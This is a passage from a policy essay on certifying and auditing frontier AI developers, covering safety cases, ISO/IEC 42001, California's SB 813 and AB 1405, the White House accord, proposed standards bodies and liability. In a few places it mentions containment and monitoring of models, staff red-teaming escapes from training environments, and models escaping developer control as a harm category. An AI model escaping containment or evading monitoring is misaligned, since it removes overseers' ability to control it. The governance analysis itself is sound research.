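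*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team documents how it will train the model to behave as intended, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the team's argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team must respond. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the argument, staff must start a plan for pausing every affected run.

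The dissent and the vetoes improve on the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group only advises, but everyone with a veto still works for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the end of September. By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and that teams of its strongest models were continuously trying to break out of its training environments. Those attempts would be useful evidence for the containment part of a safety case.

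thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. His doubt is reasonable, since completing every item on a list still leaves somebody to argue that the items together make the run safe enough.

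The public can learn little from a case that only the company and its auditors read. The guidelines promise public reports after investigations of serious incidents, which is different from publishing the argument for going ahead with a run. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report comes closer to a published case that outsiders have examined. Brundage and colleagues also cite an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released. Each review covered a particular risk or release, so neither assesses the company as a whole.

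### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already obtain a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier checks that this system exists and operates within a stated part of the business.

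A certificate holder has shown that somebody is responsible for these tasks and that the company performs them regularly. This has some value, since most of the frameworks SaferAI scored don't mention internal audit. The holder hasn't shown that any particular model is safe or that its safeguards would stop an attacker. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can qualify with lax ones. An AAL-2 auditor would go further by repeating the company's capability tests and attacking its safeguards.

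Ziosi and colleagues add that ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task. The maker of a tool for sorting job applications can list the tool's intended uses fairly completely, but a frontier developer can't do this for its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001. This is weaker than claiming certification because nobody has to check it.

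### Passing a developer with a weak gate

The strongest objection to certifying the process is that a developer can faithfully follow a bad rule. Suppose red-teamers get dangerous help from an OpenAI model in one in five attacks. The Safety Advisory Group recommends against release, but leadership overrules it and decides that the safeguards meet the standard in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the company has run every test and recorded every decision, an auditor who checks only compliance has to pass it. The auditor could report the one-in-five figure but could not call it a breach.

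A more precise rule does not solve this, because xAI's former criterion for honesty was lax, and an auditor would also have had to pass any model that met it.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge adequacy as well as compliance. Auditors would compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. An auditor could then report that the developer followed its deployment gate but that the gate was too weak.

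However, best practice is a poor standard while the whole industry is immature. Even the frameworks that SaferAI scored highest set no measurable safeguard threshold against misuse, so an auditor could not take a figure from them. A standard based on what competitors do also shares the weakness of a marginal-risk clause. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against.

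For the developer in this example, an adequate standard would have to state the largest share of attackers who may get dangerous help, and how much time and skill those attackers have. It would also have to specify the evidence required, including how many attacks red-teamers must attempt and whether they must test the version that hardly ever refuses. It would require the auditor to fail a developer that cannot produce this evidence, so that missing tests do not count in the developer's favour. Without such rules, two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts on the same safeguards.

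OpenAI supports part of this. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports its view that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards. But deciding how many attackers may get through means deciding how much harm is acceptable. Certifying the process therefore postpones the choice of a risk threshold, which somebody has to make before an auditor can judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

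A company can meet written standards and still have a poor safety culture, which its staff may notice before outsiders do. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned. He argues that reformers must look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture. A team that wants to release a model can meet a requirement for dissent by assigning it to a friendly colleague the night before. Auditors could detect some of this by interviewing staff and reading drafts, but Brundage and colleagues include a full assessment of safety culture only at AAL-3.

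### A public threshold with a safety case as evidence

The two approaches can be combined. A public authority sets a risk threshold as the target, the developer submits a safety case arguing that its model meets it, and an auditor checks the evidence and looks for flaws in the argument. Aviation uses a similar combination, limiting the probability that a system fails and requiring a set process for developing the software inside it.

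In the invented example, the certificate would name the 1-in-10,000 limit and list what the auditor had verified, such as the red-teaming results and the twenty drills. It would separately list what the auditor had only judged reasonable, such as the number of attackers. It would name the events that cancel it, including a bypass that stays open for more than a day. If the argument failed, a later reviewer could see which part was wrong.

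OpenAI has since proposed a similar structure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell when a model has reached a threshold. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass.

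A developer that must meet a fixed target may choose its assumptions to reach it. In the example, the developer assumed a 5 percent annual chance of a bypass, and its case failed after ten drills. If it had assumed 2 percent, the same ten drills would have been enough, and nobody has the data to show that 2 percent is wrong. The authority should therefore set such figures before any developer submits a case, and revise them for everyone as evidence comes in. A developer that thinks a figure is too pessimistic could still pass by running more drills or vetting its customers more strictly.

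## Who would certify, and what a pass or a failure would change

No public authority has yet published such figures for AI models. In 2026, however, American lawmakers and companies adopted or proposed nine arrangements for outsiders to examine a developer's models or safety work. Three are state laws, one is a voluntary agreement with the White House, and five are still plans.

### State laws that create auditors

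Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It creates a new kind of assessor, the independent verification organisation, and the state formally recognises these organisations' expertise in judging AI risks. The enacted text gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations qualify for the designation and what would make them lose it (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

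Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the state judges an assessor's competence and lets the assessor decide how to measure a model's risk. A developer may pay its assessor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Every year, each assessor must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature. The law does not require assessors to publish their findings about any developer.

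SB 813 gives assessors no right of access, and no developer has to hire one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. The enacted law leaves out the state standards commission and the assessments against an "advanced safety standard" that were in the more ambitious version the California Assembly analysed in June.

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, covers auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering. Auditors must give the audited company a signed report. They may not have interests that would impair their objectivity, and they may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version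 would have banned them from taking such a job for twelve months afterwards. The public can report misconduct, and the state agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency expected an earlier version to cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a registered auditor could check whether they do. But the two California laws regulate auditors without requiring any developer to have an audit. Illinois's SB 315 does require outside audits, starting in 2028, possibly a year before California's register opens.

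### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September may have auditors long before these state rules apply. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord. The National Law Review describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

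On 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The auditor may therefore start work before the minimum standards exist. The accord also leaves each company to choose and pay its auditor. It does not define independence, guarantee access or require anyone to publish the results. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company should fix it, but the accord does not require it to delay a release in the meantime. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).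 One sentence near the end of the accord says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

### Proposals for a body that could block a release

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. TechCentral reports that AI companies would fund the body and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to thirty days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Executive Order 14409 also limits voluntary review to thirty days, though an earlier draft had set the limit at ninety, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

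Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since taken up the idea without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. An aggregator has reported that the body has already launched, but this is unconfirmed.

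The proposed body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, who argues that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". FINRA can fine or expel its members. Brokers who deal with the public must join it, and a federal agency approves its rules. Without similar powers, mandatory membership and federal approval of its rules, the new body would resemble FINRA mainly in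 its funding.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has since shared a narrower draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) calls it an early, private draft. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review the largest developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

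The judge could act only against a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The summary sets numerical thresholds for severity but gives no probability at which a judge should intervene, so a 5 percent annual chance of such an attack and a 1-in-42,000 chance might both count as foreseeable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the procedure. If the bill's limits applied to export controls, Commerce could no longer shut down a model overnight on its own authority, as it did with Fable 5.

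California's experts, by contrast, recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Under the recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. Legislators would still have to pass these measures, and Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation.

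The table compares the main arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Status | Who sets the standard | Who tests | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Law; rules for assessors due by January 2028 | Assessors propose their methods; the state approves the assessors | State-designated assessors, if a developer hires one | Nothing automatic |
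| AB 1405, California | Law; register due by January 2029 | State law | Registered auditors | The auditor reports to the company |
| White House accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Each company | An auditor the company chooses | The company should fix the problem; no legal penalty |
| Hassabis's standards body | Proposal | The body | The body | Eventually, no release in the United States |
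| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned; launch unconfirmed | The industry body | Auditors it certifies | Undefined |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Congress sets the severity of harm | Registered evaluators | A judge may halt the model in extreme cases |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | The state | Independent testers | The state may order a shutdown in an emergency |

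### When the company under review does the checking or pays for it

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a manufacturer check its own work. American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. Those engineers know the aircraft far better than a small agency could, but Boeing paid the people who were supposed to represent the regulator. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey cited in the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the crashes, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded perceived undue pressure.

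Boeing also controlled what the regulator knew. During development it made the software that pushed the nose down considerably more powerful, and the FAA group that decided on pilot training did not learn of the change in time. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. Even an honest AI auditor could be misled in the same way if it lacked its own access to models and records.

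Credit rating agencies were separate companies from the banks whose securities they rated, but they still had a conflict of interest. Banks that sold securities backed by home loans paid agencies such as Moody's to rate those securities, and could go to a rival if they disliked the rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly because the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, but an agency that wanted to keep its clients had little reason to question a model that produced high ratings.

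SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only part of this problem. An assessor that fails a developer is still paid this year but may lose next year's contract. The Cato Institute says that letting developers choose auditors without government licences avoids the usual problems of licensing. A government-appointed assessor might also lack the necessary skills or come under political pressure, but a developer that chooses its own assessor can choose a lenient one.

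An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), suggests a remedy. Factories there had hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, some factories instead had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that others would repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

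Random assignment would achieve less in AI, where few evaluators are qualified and no instrument measures a model's danger the way a probe measures smoke. The common fund and the repeated tests would be easier to copy. Developers could pay a levy to a public body, which would appoint the assessor and have another team repeat part of the work.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work alongside staff and can see problems that never reach a final report. Such access might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the attack.

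OpenAI's four agreements from November give outside evaluators more access than most have had, but none of the groups will check whether the company follows its own commitments. They also have no legal right to return when the agreements end.

The agreements came soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and the dismissals are still disputed. The researchers' account of the new assessments conflicts with OpenAI's published terms, but that does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them, so the dismissals are weak evidence about how it treats critics. An evaluator could still be more confident about reporting bad news if a regulator, rather than the company, decided whether the evaluator kept its access.

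Evaluators also have few people for the work. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, which amounts to two person-years. The 600 person-years of attacks needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take a team of that size a century. Automation would shorten this, but somebody would still have to check the results.

Money should be easier to find. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so auditing all eleven leading developers once would cost at least $11 million, a small sum for this industry. It is harder to fund evaluators without making them dependent on the companies. METR has traditionally relied on donations and has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers, but not payment for its evaluations. Refusing payment protects its independence but makes its capacity depend on donors.

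Developers also recruit from the same small group of experts, usually at higher pay. The twelve-month ban on joining an audited company, which California dropped from AB 1405, would have reduced auditors' temptation to please a future employer. It might also have discouraged good researchers from becoming auditors. Paying auditors during the waiting period would be better than letting them negotiate a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

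### What a certificate could do in law

A certificate could be a condition of release, a defence in court, something customers require, or simply information. The more a developer stands to lose by failing, the harder it will press for a lenient threshold.

If a developer needs a certificate to release a model, failing could cost it far more than the audit. If the model would earn $50 million a week, a three-month delay would cost about $650 million. That loss would justify spending heavily on better safeguards, but also on lawyers and lobbyists. The developer would have reason to dispute the choice of test, the estimated number of attackers and the competence of the testers. The certifier would also face pressure to be strict, because the public would blame it for any disaster involving a model it had passed.

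The outcome would often depend on who has to prove the case, and when the evidence is very uncertain, that may matter more than where the limit is set. In the earlier example with wide error ranges, the best estimate of the risk was exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, but the plausible range ran from 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 185. A developer would fail to prove its model safe because much of that range is above the limit, and a government would fail to prove the model dangerous because much of it is below. Hassabis's final stage puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic's bill puts it on the government.

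A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits can remove its financial reason to reduce risk below the threshold. Suppose a developer just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. If it is fully liable, its expected cost is $10 million a year, so it should spend $3 million a year on an extra safeguard that halves the risk and saves it $5 million. If the certificate gives it complete immunity, it loses this reason to buy the safeguard. In practice, liability is a weaker incentive for a small developer, which would go bankrupt long before it paid $100 billion.

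An earlier version of SB 813 might have led to such protection. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises that version as a framework that could shield developers of certified models in civil cases. Under the enacted law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell the court that it hired an assessor, but the victims can still argue that it should have done more.

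Supporters of stronger protection can answer that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits, especially as a bad report might be used against them. Developers also face legal uncertainty, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. As a compromise, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victims showed that it had withheld information from the assessor or ignored a danger it knew about.

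Any protection should also cover only what the assessor examined. A class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-fraud law and argues that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A certificate for biological misuse should not affect that case. The Cato Institute thinks courts might come to treat the White House accord's audits as normal industry practice, which could affect future cases even for companies that never signed the accord.

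Customers may ask for a certificate to protect themselves. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented to AI companies on 4 December, say that developers and the businesses deploying their models should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles have no legal force, but a hospital that expected to share the blame would want evidence about a model before buying it. It would worry mainly about patient records, wrong advice and sudden interruptions of service. Developers would compete to satisfy those concerns, but customers might give little attention to a threshold for biological attacks on strangers.

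The threshold matters least when a certificate only provides information, because the assessor can give a range of estimates and describe its doubts without deciding whether a model can be released. But developers with poor results can decline to take part or keep the report private, as both SB 813 and the accord allow. Making the assessment and a public summary compulsory would solve much of this problem, even if the result did not determine release.

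### Whether certification protects the largest developers

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to those companies writing them. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy that the federal rules were secret, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The Cato Institute points out that the White House accord may eventually govern companies that had no say in it.

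Certification has fixed costs, which are a greater burden for small companies. A $1 million audit costs 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10 percent for one that earns $10 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems. Anthropic's proposed rules, as Baker Botts describes them, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These exemptions resolve most of the cost problem, but they also let a small company release a dangerous model without an audit. A cheap initial test of capability should therefore determine which developers need a full assessment.

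The complaint about control is stronger. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic write the tests and certify the auditors, they could choose methods that suit their own products and staff, even without acting in bad faith, since people naturally design tests around the systems they know. A rival would then have to pass tests designed by its competitors. The three founders could also end up setting a threshold that they all already meet.

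Gomez has an interest in the matter too, because Cohere's framework had the lowest score in the SaferAI study. But Cohere and nine other AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, agreed to permit some independent testing when they signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

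A public authority could use the large developers' expertise without giving them control. It could publish draft tests for comment, give small developers and outside scientists seats on its technical committees, and let any competent auditor apply. SB 813 already requires working groups that include engineers from competing companies and AI safety experts. Large companies would still have more staff to send to meetings, but their competitors could see their requests and object.

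### Foreign and open-weight models

An American certifier would have little power over a developer in China. Hassabis wants every frontier model to meet the same standard, wherever it comes from, but does not explain how the body would make Chinese companies submit to its tests. The United States could bar uncertified companies from its market, which would matter to a business selling a paid service there but much less to one whose customers are elsewhere.

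International agreement has not filled the gap. Six countries backed the Paris call, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign it. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it. Wheeler notes that earlier international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, succeeded because countries and companies that ignored their standards faced penalties. For AI, the penalties could include exclusion from large markets or cloud computing services, if enough governments took part.

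Certificates are harder still to enforce for models with public weights, because no penalty can remove the copies. A certificate for a hosted model can require the developer to ban abusers and fix a bypass within a day, and a developer that stops meeting those conditions can switch the model off. Withdrawing an open-weight model's certificate might stop reputable companies from offering the model, but attackers could keep using their copies.

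A certifier would therefore have to assume that attackers can remove every safeguard. With 1,000 serious attempts a year and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the model could pass only if each assisted attempt had at most a 1-in-10-million chance of ending in catastrophe. In the worked example the chance was 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times too high. The certificate would also have to allow for better tools and further training in later years, since letting it expire would serve no useful purpose.

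Less capable models could still meet this standard, and publishing their weights greatly benefits research and competition. For more capable models, the certifier would have to finish its work before the weights were published. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers, then release the weights months later if monitoring and further tests revealed no serious danger.

Certified developers will object that their restrictions are pointless once somebody has published an equally dangerous model. This objection resembles a marginal-risk clause. In the earlier example of four developers, the careless one later repaired its safeguards, so the others should not have relaxed theirs, but a developer that has published its weights cannot make that repair. If the public model gives attackers the same help, strict limits on that ability in other models will prevent few attacks.

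The certifier should still require evidence that the two models are equally useful to an attacker, including one with little money or technical skill, and should keep the limits on any ability the public model lacks. How much a national certificate can achieve then depends on how long the strongest certified models stay ahead of the strongest public ones. A one-year lead gives governments and companies that long to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software or improving checks on orders of synthetic DNA. If the lead is only a few weeks, they gain very little, and only an agreement that includes the developers of open-weight models could keep the total risk below the threshold.
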